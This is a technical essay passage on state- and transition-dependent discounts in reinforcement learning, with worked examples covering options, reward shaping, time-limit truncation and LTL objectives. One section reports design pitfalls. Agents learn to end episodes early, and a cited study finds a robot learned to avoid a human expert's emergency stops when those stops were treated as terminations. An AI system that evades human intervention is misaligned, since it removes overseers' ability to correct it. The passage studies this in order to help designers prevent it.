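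We can combine any number of consecutive steps this way, and the result is the same whichever neighbours we combine first. The order of the steps still matters, because each discount applies only to what comes later. If any discount is zero, the combined discount is also zero.

An option can end in different states after different numbers of steps, so its model needs a little more. Precup, Sutton and Singh, in *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options*, describe an option by its expected discounted reward and a weight for each state where it can end. The weight for s′ is

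Σ γᵏ × (probability that the option ends in s′ after k steps)

where the sum runs over all k. They prove that two options in a row combine in the same way as two steps. Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, write this with matrices. If R is the list of rewards from each starting state and P is the table of weights, then one option followed by another has rewards R₁ + P₁R₂ and weights P₁P₂.

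Take the option of keeping a low-mileage bus engine until it wears, with a constant discount of 0.9. Each period earns 1, and half the time the option continues. Its reward R and its weight W on high mileage satisfy

R = 1 + 0.9 × ½ × R, so R ≈ 1.818

W = 0.9 × ½ + 0.9 × ½ × W, so W ≈ 0.818

Replacing the worn engine has reward −0.5 and discount 0.9. The cycle from one low-mileage engine to the next therefore has reward 1.818 + 0.818 × (−0.5) = 1.409 and discount 0.818 × 0.9 = 0.736. The value of a low-mileage engine satisfies V = 1.409 + 0.736V, so V = 5.34, the same value the Bellman equation gave when applied one period at a time.

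The bus manager in this example has a constant discount per period, but the discount over a whole option is 0.818 for waiting until the engine wears and 0.9 for replacing it. Planning with options of different lengths therefore involves varying discounts, even when the discount per period is constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns with options by using the update from Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions, except that the reward covers the option's k steps and γᵏ replaces γ.

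An option's discount can also depend on where the option ends. If an option reaches a near door after one step and a far door after ten, rewards beyond the far door count for less. This is consistent with Pitis's result that the discount depends only on the state and action. That result relies on a moment when the step is over but the next state is still unknown. No such moment exists in this example, because knowing when the option ended reveals which door the agent reached.

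Combining steps can greatly reduce the computation needed for planning. Sutton and colleagues gave a planning program ready-made options for walking to each hallway in their four rooms, with the goal in one of the hallways. With single steps, each pass extended the correct values by only one cell, but with the options the program had accurate values for every cell after two passes. Silver and Ciosek built larger options out of smaller ones for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The number of passes they needed grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, whereas planning with single moves takes exponential time.

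### When the option stops but the task goes on

An option usually ends before the task that the agent is using it for. After the bus engine wears, the manager still has to pay for the replacement. If the manager treated the end of the option as the end of the task, he would value a low-mileage engine at only 1.818, which leaves out the cost of replacement and everything after it.

Sutton and colleagues split the discount at each step into γ(1 − β(s′)), which applies to the rest of the option, and γβ(s′), which applies to whatever the agent does after the option stops. Silver and Ciosek interpret the remaining 1 − γ as the probability that the whole task ends. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the option stops with probability β(s′) = 0.5, the agent continues the option with probability 0.45, moves on to something else with probability 0.45, and ends the task with probability 0.1.

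White's formula of 1 − β(s′) leaves out γ, so it matches these models only when the surrounding task has a discount of one. In general, we should evaluate the option with the product γ(s, a, s′)(1 − β(s′)) and the surrounding task with γ(s, a, s′) alone. The option can end while the surrounding task continues, but it has to end when the task does.

Another difference is that the task's discount is part of the goal, whereas β describes how long the agent plans to stick with a course of action, and stopping sooner may be better. Sutton and colleagues show this with a weight that has to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2 as quickly as possible. One option brings the weight to rest at position 1, and another takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at position 2. If the agent finishes the first option before starting the second, the weight almost stops halfway and the trip takes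 more than 200 steps. If the agent may switch as soon as switching is better, the trip takes 121 steps. Changing the task's discount can't improve the agent's performance in the same sense, because the agent would then be pursuing a different goal.

*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction by making the current option part of the agent's memory. After each observation, the agent either keeps that option or replaces it with a new one. I think this is the clearest place to put the stopping rule, because it shows that a designer can change the rule without changing the task.

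### Predictions with their own discounts

The same formula works for quantities unrelated to anyone's preferences. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) describe a robot with many small programs that each learn the answer to one question. They call the answers general value functions. Each question has its own policy, reward and stopping rule, and can also have a reward for stopping in a particular state.

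A reward of 1 for every move turns the value of a position in a game into the expected number of moves left. During a race, one prediction might cover only the first half, while another, for the runner's spouse, continues until the runner comes home for dinner. The choice of predictions doesn't change the race, so one stream of experience can train them all at once. In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, Modayil, White and colleagues (2012) had a mobile robot learn thousands of accurate predictions about its sensors at several time scales, updating them ten times a second.

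The stopping rules in *Horde* depend on the state the agent enters, which makes some questions awkward to express. White gives the example of predicting whether a taxi will hit a wall. A taxi that drives into a wall stays in the same square, so the state alone doesn't show whether it has just hit one. With transition-dependent discounts, we can give any attempted move that leaves the taxi in place a reward of 1 and a discount of 0. If every other step has reward 0 and discount 1, the value is the probability that the taxi ever hits a wall.

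In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to machines that wear out. To predict how long a machine will last, they give a reward of 1 for each step it operates and set the discount to zero when it fails. To predict how it will fail, they give a reward of 1 only when it fails in a particular way. Each prediction has its own discount, and the return is the same sum of products that White uses.

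The discount used before failure affects what these predictions mean. A low-mileage bus engine takes two periods on average to wear, and a discount of one predicts exactly that. A discount of 0.9 predicts 1.818, which is a discounted count of periods rather than the average time to wear.

The distortion can be worse for predictions of failure type. Suppose a machine is equally likely to overheat at the next step or to crack at the tenth. With a discount of 0.9, the discounted values are 0.5 for overheating and 0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.19 for cracking. Rescaling them to add up to one gives 72 percent and 28 percent. Yan and colleagues therefore allow a discount of one for failure types and a smaller discount for remaining life.

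In a simulation and on a NASA benchmark, temporal-difference learning gave better predictions than training the same network on complete records that run until failure, especially when few complete records were available. Temporal-difference learning can use a fragment of a record because it needs only one transition and the prediction for the next state.

These discounts don't need a theorem about preferences to justify them, because a discount in a prediction determines what is being predicted. It may be a poor choice for a particular question, but it can't be irrational in the way a set of preferences can.

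### Where the stopping rules come from

The definition of an option has hardly changed since 1999. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, still defines an option by an initiation set, a policy and a termination function. Recent work focuses more on how an agent can find useful options by itself, including where they should stop.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns subtasks that recur in several tasks into options. Each option has its own stopping rule and a simplified description of the state that contains only local information. An agent can then reuse the option in a new task that differs in other respects.

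Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, argue that existing methods make subgoals too specific. If a subgoal fixes every feature of the state, the option is useful only in a small region, and the agent ends up with too many options to manage. Their method selects a few relevant features for each subgoal. In White's terms, the discount is zero on entering any state where those features have the right values. A robot's option for opening a door could then stop whenever the door is open, regardless of where the chairs are. The method explored quickly in three image-based tasks with rare rewards, including the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

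In all this work, an algorithm chooses the subtasks' discount functions, and nobody has to hold the preferences they imply. The only reason to use these functions is that the resulting options help with the main task, so the preference axioms apply only to the main task's discount.

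## What changes for the person who specifies a task?

A discount function gives the designer one more number to choose for every transition. It can make a task easier to describe, but it also gives the agent new incentives, and some design habits that are harmless with a constant discount become mistakes.

### The taxi experiment

White tested several discounts on a simulated taxi that drives on a five-by-five grid, collects a passenger at one platform and delivers them to another. The reward is −1 per step, except that a successful pickup or drop-off gives 0. Turning right adds a penalty of 0.05, turning left 0.1 and reversing direction 0.2, and these penalties double when the passenger is on board. The direction the taxi faces at the pickup therefore affects the total penalty for the rest of the trip.

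White treated the pickup as the end of a subtask. Hard termination gives the pickup transition a discount of 0, so the agent ignores everything after it. Soft termination gives it a small positive discount, here 0.1, so the rest of the trip still counts a little. All other transitions have a discount of 0.99.

In White's example, the taxi starts facing east. The passenger is two squares to the east and one to the north, and wants to go to a platform one square west and four squares south of the pickup. Both versions take eight moves, but they turn at different places:

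| Discount at pickup | Turns before pickup | Turns after pickup | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (soft) | left, right (0.15) | right, right (0.20) | −7.7 |
| 0 (hard) | left (0.10) | left, left (0.40) | −8 |

With hard termination, the taxi saves a turn on the way to the passenger but arrives facing north, which increases the penalty for the second half of the trip. White's totals match these routes if one move has no penalty and every turn has twice the stated penalty. Doubling all the turning penalties doesn't change which route is better.

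The soft version's route seems inconsistent with the stated costs. It costs 0.05 more before the pickup and saves 0.2 afterwards, so an exact maximizer should choose it only if the discount at the pickup is above about 0.25. Either the program differed from its description or its solution wasn't exact. The principle doesn't depend on this example, though. A large enough saving after the pickup can affect the route if the discount there is positive, but not if it is 0.

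In a third version, the discount depends on the state alone and is zero whenever the taxi is at the pickup platform with the passenger on board. This taxi collects the passenger, then drives one square away and back forever, because each time it reaches the platform, the zero discount cuts off all later negative rewards. White puts the return for going back at −2.6, which is higher than the return for completing the trip.

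White also compared these versions with constant discounts, averaging over 5,000 runs of 100 steps:

| Discount | Trips completed | Turning cost |
|---|---|---|
| Soft termination | 7.74 | 5.54 |
| Hard termination | 7.73 | 5.83 |
| State-dependent zero | 0.00 | 18.8 |
| Constant, 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.00 to 0.04 | about 2.5 |
| Constant, 0.7 | 7.12 | 4.52 |
| Constant, 0.8 | 7.34 | 4.62 |
| Constant, 0.9 | 3.52 | 4.57 |
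| Constant, 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.45 |

White expected that a constant discount would in theory give the same routes as soft termination, and attributed the failures to numerical imprecision. Almost every step earns −1, so good and bad actions differ only slightly in an endless discounted sum. That explanation is plausible for discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, but the lower constants may fail because they make the agent short-sighted. A pickup earns 1 more than an ordinary step. If it is six steps away and the discount is 0.6, that advantage is worth 0.6⁶, or about 0.047, which is less than the penalty for one right turn. At 0.7 it is worth about 0.12, and the taxi does well.

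The table's support for soft termination is also weaker than it seems, because soft termination did no better than the best constant discount. Each trip includes two free steps, so soft termination earns about −100 + 15.48 − 5.54 = −90.1 per 100 steps, while a constant discount of 0.8 earns −100 + 14.68 − 4.62 = −89.9. Soft termination would still have spared a designer the search for that constant, since 0.6 and 0.9 were both much worse. White judges the example routes by their total reward, which counts both halves of the trip equally, so the 0.1 discount is only a tool for finding a good route and doesn't express a preference.

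### Paying for a lower discount

Suppose an agent can reach the same state by two different transitions, and the best return it can get from there is −20. The first transition has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, so the total is −20. The second has a reward of −5 and a discount of 0.5, so the total is −5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −15. The agent chooses the second transition and accepts the −5 reward because the discount halves the negative return that follows. If the best return were 20 instead, the totals would be 20 and 5, and the agent would choose the first transition.

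Lowering the discount factor by d changes the total utility by −d times the utility of what follows, so an agent prefers a lower factor before a bad future and a higher one before a good future. For example, it will give up as much as 10 units of reward to lower the factor from 1 to 0.5 before a future worth −20, and as much as 4 to raise it from 1 to 1.2 before a future worth 20.

This is the right behaviour if the discount expresses what the designer wants. A bus manager who doesn't care about a bus after selling it should accept a low price for one that needs expensive repairs. The incentive causes trouble when the designer chose the discount for another reason. Suppose a walking robot earns −1 per step until it reaches a door ten steps away, and the designer ends the episode when it falls, to save computing time. The robot's total reward is −1 if it falls at once and −10 if it walks to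 the door, so the best policy is to fall.

The opposite happens when the future is good. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on fast autonomous driving, points out that if a collision ends the episode, the agent learns the value of only the rewards up to the first collision. A car with a good future then has a reason to avoid collisions even without a penalty for them.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) tested such an incentive in isolation. In the experiment, an expert watched a robot and could trigger an emergency stop. When the training program treated the stop as a termination, the robot learned to avoid interventions even though no reward depended on them. It also ignored the earlier policy it was supposed to stay close to, and its success rate collapsed. The paper therefore recommends that designers not mark these stops as terminal.

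A designer can also use the incentive on purpose. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies each step's discount by e^(−λc), where c measures how badly the step breaks a safety constraint and λ sets the severity of the penalty. With λ = 0.7 and c = 1, a violation roughly halves the weight of the future. The penalty is about 10 if the future is worth 20, but only about 1 if it is worth 2. If the future is worth less than zero, the violation increases the total value because it gives that future less weight. A designer who wants to discourage violations this way has to make sure the future is usually worth more than zero.

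### Adding a constant to the rewards

Whether a future has positive or negative utility depends on where we set the zero of utility, and the preferences don't determine that. As we saw when deriving the formula, adding c to every utility means adding c(1 − γ(t)) to the reward for each transition t.

Adding 30 to every utility raises the value of the future in the earlier example from −20 to 10. The transition with a discount of 1 keeps its reward of 0, so its total is 10. The transition with a discount of 0.5 has its reward raised by 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15, from −5 to 10, so its total is 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, which is still better by 5. The agent now chooses the lower discount before a good future, because the higher reward outweighs the loss from discounting. A designer therefore has to look at the reward and the discount together to see what an agent will seek.

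Designers often add the same number to every reward, for example to make all rewards positive. This is safe in an endless task with a constant discount γ below one, because adding b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. When the discount varies, it can change which policy is best. On Pitis's cliff, staying on the high path forever is worth 50, and dropping to the middle path and staying there is worth −2. If we add 10 to every reward, the first plan is worth 35/0.5 = 70 and the second is worth 8 + 0.9 × 10/0.125 = 80. If a rockfall has blocked the way to the low path, the agent will now wrongly leave the high path.

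Adding a constant to every reward can also change the best policy in an episodic task, because the discount is usually one before the last step and zero on it. In White's chain of three states, every step earns −1, so the agent finishes quickly. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, every step earns 1 and the best policy never finishes. The safe change is to add c(1 − γ(t)), which adds c to the last step and nothing to the ordinary steps before it.

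### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a way to change rewards by different amounts in different states without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how good the state is. The change rewards progress towards states with higher potential, so the agent can learn faster.

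We can derive the version for a varying discount from the same formula as before. Let the transition t lead from s to s′. Define the new utility of any continuation as its old utility minus the potential of the state where it starts, so that u(h) = u′(h) + Φ(s′) for a continuation h from s′. Then

u′(t·h) = u(t·h) − Φ(s)

= r(t) + γ(t)u(h) − Φ(s)

= [r(t) + γ(t)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ(t)u′(h)

The part in square brackets is the new reward. All continuations from the same state lose the same amount of utility, so the agent's choices don't change, but rankings of trajectories from different starting states can. If Φ is −c in every state, the new reward is r(t) + c(1 − γ(t)), which is the safe shift described above.

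The three-state chain shows why shaping helps. If the potentials are −3, −2 and −1, minus the number of steps to the finish, then with shaping each step to the right earns 0. This includes the last step, where the discount is zero and the reward is −1 + 0 × (−3) + 1 = 0. Going left earns −1 from s₁ and −2 from the other two states, so the agent learns about a mistake immediately rather than at the end of the episode.

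*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states that the shaping term must use the same discount as the agent. When the discount varies, the two must match on every transition. Suppose the bus manager's discount is 0.5 for keeping a worn engine and 0.9 for everything else. From high mileage, replacing worn engines is worth 4.31 and never replacing them is worth 0.4. The designer gives both states a potential of 10 but uses 0.9 in every shaping term, which adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to every reward. Replacing is now worth −5.69 and never replacing is worth −0.8/0.5 = −1.6, so the manager keeps the worn engine. The correct shaping term for keeping it is 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5, which restores the original gap of 3.91.

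Instead of using a potential Φ to change the rewards, a learning program can start its value estimates at Φ and get the same effect, as *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) explains. The algebra also works when the discount varies, because the first correction to such an estimate contains the same term, γ(t)Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The effect on a whole trajectory depends on how it ends. When we add up the shaped rewards over n steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel. The total changes by

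γ₁γ₂…γₙΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), so that term is harmless. With a constant discount, the other term is γⁿΦ(sₙ), and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that it vanishes in an endless task if γ is below one and Φ is bounded. With a varying discount, the product of the discounts has to shrink to zero instead. If the last transition of an episode has a discount of zero, the term vanishes by itself.

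The term survives if the program stops counting rewards at the end of an episode and the last discount isn't zero. Suppose the potential is 8 next to the goal and 0 far away. An agent that ends the episode next to the goal keeps a bonus of 8 for not reaching it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) warns that such a term can change the best policy, because the agent can affect where it ends up. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero at the last step.

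A designer may also want to improve the potential during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if the shaping term uses the value of Φ(s) when the agent left s and the value of Φ(s′) when it arrived in s′. If a program later recomputes Φ(s′) with the improved potential but keeps the old Φ(s), the theorem no longer applies, because the intermediate potentials may not cancel.

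### Time limits that aren't part of the task

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps even though the task could go on. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, calls this truncation and reserves "termination" for endings that are part of the task. According to the documentation for Gymnasium's own taxi environment, an episode terminates when the taxi drops off the passenger, and an optional time limit truncates it after 200 steps.

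We treat termination as a transition with a discount of zero. Truncation ends only the recording, so it doesn't change the discount. A learning program should therefore use the target r after a termination and r + γ(t)V(s′) after a truncation, where V(s′) is its value estimate for the state in which the time limit stopped the episode.

Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step, could continue forever, and has a discount of 0.99, so its value is 100. If the program treats a limit of 200 steps as termination, one transition in 200 has a discount of zero. If the robot can't observe the step count, the discount is effectively random and averages 0.99 × 199/200 ≈ 0.985. Temporal-difference learning then gives a value of about 67, or about 91 if the limit is 1,000 steps.

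Sometimes the limit is part of the task. In *Gymnasium*'s example, a racing car stops after a certain number of laps. If the race is that long, the ending is a termination, and the agent should do as well as it can over those laps. If the designer only wanted to stop the recording, the agent should drive as if the race continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that when the limit is part of the task, the state has to include the remaining time, since it may be sensible to take more risks near the end.

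Programs can get this wrong even when the designer knows the difference. Many simulators start a new episode automatically, so the next state in memory belongs to the new episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast reinforcement learning computations, therefore requires a separate value for the state in which a truncated episode stopped. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, save that state itself when they train simulated legged robots. Their learning target is

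r + γmV(s′)

where m is 0 after a real failure, such as a fall, and 1 after an ordinary step or a timeout. They save the state rather than an estimate of its value because their algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, reuses old transitions many times, and a saved estimate would soon be out of date. Together with better limits on the robots' actions, less erratic exploration at the start and targets that span several steps, this correction brought the algorithm level with PPO, the standard method for such robots.

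How much the error matters depends on the task. Rawat calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail and cites losses of 20 to 40 percent on standard simulated robots. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that handling the distinction correctly helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that reach the time limit more often than others.

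Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether people would notice such errors. They deliberately corrupted the data passing between four simulated environments and the training program, and one of their faults reported a time limit as a termination. On a pendulum-balancing task, the usual check that the agent's return has risen enough caught 1 of 21 faults when at most a tenth of the values were wrong, and 9 when every value was wrong. Comparing the environment's record of each step with the trainer's record caught every fault and typically added about 3 percent to the training time.

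Of 728 faulty runs that passed the checks on their learning curves, 723 produced policies that scored about as well as those from normal runs. These figures cover all kinds of faults, and all four tasks give frequent rewards, so they don't show that time-limit errors are harmless in other tasks. In 12 runs with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Gou and Lu changed only an observation that followed a fall, which ends the episode. The trained network was identical to the one from the normal run, because the program never uses the value of a state after a termination.

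If a program adds up actual rewards instead of estimating the value of the last state, the designer can let the episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that, with a discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, another 459 steps are enough to keep the missing part of the return below 1.

The same confusion affects the evaluation of finished policies. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes robots that run out of time while handling objects. If the evaluator assumes they would never have succeeded, the estimates are too pessimistic.

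Language models have a similar problem with limits on the length of their answers. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model was trained to solve arithmetic puzzles, but a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) cut off every answer. All of them counted as failures, so the model had no better answers to learn from. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3 percent of the answers were cut off, and the average reward reached 2.96 out of about 3. *ScienceIDE* (2026) includes the rewards of unfinished attempts in the average used to judge other attempts, but doesn't train the model on the text of the unfinished ones.

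### When the length of a step changes

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions per second with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward one second away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If the designer speeds the robot up to fifty decisions per second and keeps the same discount factor, the weight falls to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The robot now discounts delayed rewards much more heavily, although nobody meant to change its goal.

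*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives the correction. Let D(t) be the weight of a reward after a delay of t. If the effect of an extra delay doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited, then D(t + s) = D(t)D(s). The only continuous solutions have the form D(t) = e^(−λt), so a step of length h needs a discount of e^(−λh). For the faster robot, this is the fifth root of 0.99, or about 0.998. The designer should also divide continuous rewards, such as a reward for staying upright, by five, but leave one-off rewards unchanged.

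*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a similar rule when training a controller for a rotating detonation engine. It sets the discount so that 1/(1 − γ) steps always cover the same amount of physical time. In one setup, with a horizon of ten time units, training went better with this rule than with a fixed discount per step. For a step of length h, the rule then gives γ = 1 − h/10, which is close to the exponential formula for short steps but not for long ones. Two steps of five units would have a combined discount of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whereas one step of ten units would have a discount of zero. The exponential formula is therefore the better choice when step lengths vary widely.

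Step lengths can also vary within a single task. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose how long to plan while a game such as Pac-Man or Tetris continues. If the agent plans for k frames, they discount what follows by γᵏ, as for any option that lasts k steps. Using γ for every decision, regardless of its length, would understate the loss from longer planning whenever the future was good, and the agent would plan for too long.

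Discounting once per decision is still legitimate for someone who cares about the number of decisions rather than elapsed time. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) tried discounting per decision and by elapsed time on lifts, where the time between decisions varies. Elapsed time seems the more natural measure for lifts, because passengers' waits are measured in seconds.

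The discount for a single event shouldn't change with the step length. If White's taxi took two steps to cross each square in the same time, the ordinary discount would rise from 0.99 to its square root, about 0.995, but the 0.1 at the pickup should stay the same. Taking the square root of 0.1 too would give the rest of the trip about three times its intended weight. A designer can avoid this by recording the discounts for time and for events separately, and multiplying them only when the step length is known.

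## Can a varying discount express goals about what happens again and again?

Suppose a robot must visit its charging station infinitely often. The time between visits doesn't matter, as long as another visit always follows. Researchers in verification, the field that checks whether systems meet formal specifications, have used state-dependent discounts to train agents on such goals. They started from the problem of getting ordinary learning programs to maximize the probability of meeting a specification, rather than from preference axioms, and found that using two discount factors solved it approximately.

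### A goal that no finite stretch settles

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the charging requirement. It describes endless sequences of events by adding words such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. The requirement becomes "always eventually at the charger", which means that at every moment a visit to the charger is still to come.

A program can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state as it follows what the agent does. Some of its states are accepting, and the agent meets the requirement if the automaton enters accepting states infinitely often, which is called a Büchi condition. The charging requirement needs only two states. The automaton is in the accepting state when the robot is at the charger and in the other state when it isn't.

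More complicated requirements need more memory. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a nursery robot that must keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a dangerous spot, and notify an adult if the baby wakes. The automaton for these rules has 47 states. The agent's state combines its position with the automaton's state, which gives 940 possibilities.

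A finite recording can never show whether the robot meets the charging requirement. After a thousand visits it may never charge again, and after a thousand steps without a visit it may start charging regularly. (Some other requirements are easier. One step into the dangerous spot settles that the robot has broken the rule against it.)

This is why the preference axioms are of little help here. If an endless future has utility 1 when it meets the charging requirement and 0 when it doesn't, adding one more step at the start never changes its utility. So u(t·h) = u(h), and every transition has reward 0 and discount factor 1. As with long-run average reward, these rewards can't be used to compare policies. The goal also violates Pitis's horizon continuity, because a plan to charge regularly for n steps and then stop for good has utility 0 however large n is. Eventual dominance doesn't help either,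 since no finite stretch is better than any other.

### Why paying for each visit fails

Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting step, with a constant discount, makes the return depend on how often those steps occur. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this frequency isn't what matters. They compare a policy that is certain to produce an accepting step every ten steps with one that has a 50 percent chance of making every step accepting and a 50 percent chance of never producing an accepting step. The first policy is better because it always meets the requirement that accepting steps keep recurring.

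With a constant discount of 0.99, the first policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5, and the second is worth ½ × 100 = 50. Average reward also wrongly ranks the second policy higher, at 0.5 against 0.1 for the first.

### Two discounts

Bozkurt and colleagues use one discount, γB, at accepting states and a larger one, γ, everywhere else:

| | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting state | 1 − γB | γB |
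| Any other state | 0 | γ |

Take a path that starts at an accepting state and returns to one every k steps. Each round has one accepting state and k − 1 others, so its value V satisfies

V = (1 − γB) + γB × γ^(k−1) × V

and therefore

V = (1 − γB) / (1 − γB × γ^(k−1))

With γB = 0.99, γ = 0.9999 and k = 10, this is about 0.918. A path that accepts at every step has k = 1 and is worth exactly 1. Hahn and colleagues' two policies are now worth about 0.918 and ½ × 1 = 0.5, so they are ranked correctly.

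Now take a path that accepts n times and then never again. Its value is highest if no time passes between visits, and then it is

(1 − γB)(1 + γB + … + γB^(n−1)) = 1 − γB^n

For n = 5 this is about 0.049, so five visits earn very little.

The numbers are easier to understand as a lottery with a single prize of 1. Each visit to the charger wins the prize and ends the game with probability 1 − γB, here 1 in 100. Each step elsewhere ends the game without a prize with probability 1 − γ, here 1 in 10,000. A robot that keeps returning to the charger will almost certainly win unless the game ends first, whereas one that stops after five visits will probably not win.

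### The limit theorem

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as both discounts approach one, the value of each state approaches the probability of meeting the requirement from there. The theorem covers processes with finitely many states and policies that depend only on the current state, including the automaton's. It also requires that

(1 − γ) / (1 − γB) → 0

so γ has to approach one faster than γB. One rule that satisfies this is 1 − γ = (1 − γB)², as in the second and fourth rows below.

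| γB | γ | A visit every 10 steps, forever | At most, for 5 visits and then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.918 | 0.049 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.527 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.991 | 0.005 |

Raising γB alone from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the chance that the robot that meets the requirement wins the prize, because each visit is ten times less likely to win it while the danger between visits stays the same. If the two discounts are equal, the value in the third column approaches 0.1, the share of time the robot spends at the charger, so the value again depends on how often the robot visits.

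The proof uses the fact that, in a finite process, a robot with a fixed policy eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that group. If the group contains an accepting state, the average time between visits to it is finite, and the condition on the discounts makes the value approach 1. Otherwise, the robot visits accepting states only finitely many times, and the bound 1 − γB^n makes the value approach 0. Averaging over the two cases gives the probability of success.

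The restriction to policies that depend only on the current state matters because a robot could otherwise meet the requirement by waiting 10 steps before its next visit, then 100, then 1,000 and so on. With discounts of 0.99 and 0.9999, this path is worth only about 0.04, and under the squared rule its value falls towards zero as the discounts rise. Excluding such policies loses little, because at least one of the remaining policies always achieves the highest possible probability of meeting the requirement.

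There are also only finitely many such policies without random choices. Once each policy's value is close enough to its probability of success, the policy with the highest value is the one most likely to succeed. So in any given process the discounts only have to pass some threshold below one.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on simulated robots that sometimes slip sideways. They trained the robots for 100,000 episodes, using discounts of 0.99 and 0.99999. In one task, the shortest route to a safe resting place carried a 20 percent risk of entering a forbidden cell, and the robot learned a longer route that avoided this risk. The nursery robot learned different routes depending on whether the baby was asleep or awake.

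### What goes wrong below the threshold

Suppose the robot can sit at a charger where, at each step, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the power fails for good. The power will certainly fail at some point, so the probability of charging infinitely often is zero. But with γB = 0.99 the value is

0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.9999

The prize lottery is almost always over before the power fails. A reliable charger that the robot can reach only every ten steps is worth 0.918, so the robot chooses the charger that is certain to fail. To correct this, a designer would have to move γB much closer to 1 and γ closer still, and would have to know that such rare failures were possible.

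Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the threshold depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. They also prove that with a constant discount below one, no choice of rewards works for all transition probabilities, even for the simpler goal of reaching a state once. This holds even if rewards can depend on the whole history. For example, if one action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and another is certain to reach it but may take a very long time, the discount can make the first look better.

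An experiment by Hahn and colleagues shows a related practical problem. They made the lottery's prize a target state, gave each accepting step a probability 1 − ζ of leading there, and trained the agent to reach it. The agent had two routes. One had accepting steps all the way along but ended in a place with none. The other had no accepting steps until the end, where they continued forever.

In theory the second route is better for every ζ between zero and one. But if ζ is 0.5 and the first route has 20 accepting steps, the agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting past them without reaching the target. At low values of ζ, Q-learning rated the routes as equally good, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. At higher values the success rate jumped to 1.

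### Setting one discount to exactly one

The discount at accepting states, γB, can't be one, because the reward 1 − γB would then be zero. But the discount at other states, γ, can be one, which removes the penalty for slow returns. A path that visits the charger every ten steps, or every thousand, is then worth exactly 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) recommend essentially this in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*. They give a reward of 1 for each accepting step and discount only when the agent earns a reward, so the designer chooses one number instead of two. Their values equal those of the two-discount version with γ = 1, divided by 1 − γB.

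The difficulty is that the Bellman equation may then have more than one solution. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, give an example with three states. From the first state, the agent can move to an accepting state or to a non-accepting one, and it stays forever in whichever it enters. The equations for these two states are

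V(accepting) = 1 − γB + γB × V(accepting)

V(non-accepting) = V(non-accepting)

The first equation gives a value of 1. Any number satisfies the second. The true value there is 0, but a program that settled on 2 would send the agent to the wrong state.

Xuan and colleagues prove that the true values are the only solution of the Bellman equation that assigns zero to every state in a rejecting trap (a group of non-accepting states that the agent keeps revisiting and can't leave). If γ is below one, the solution is unique without this condition, since in a one-state trap V = γV holds only when V is zero.

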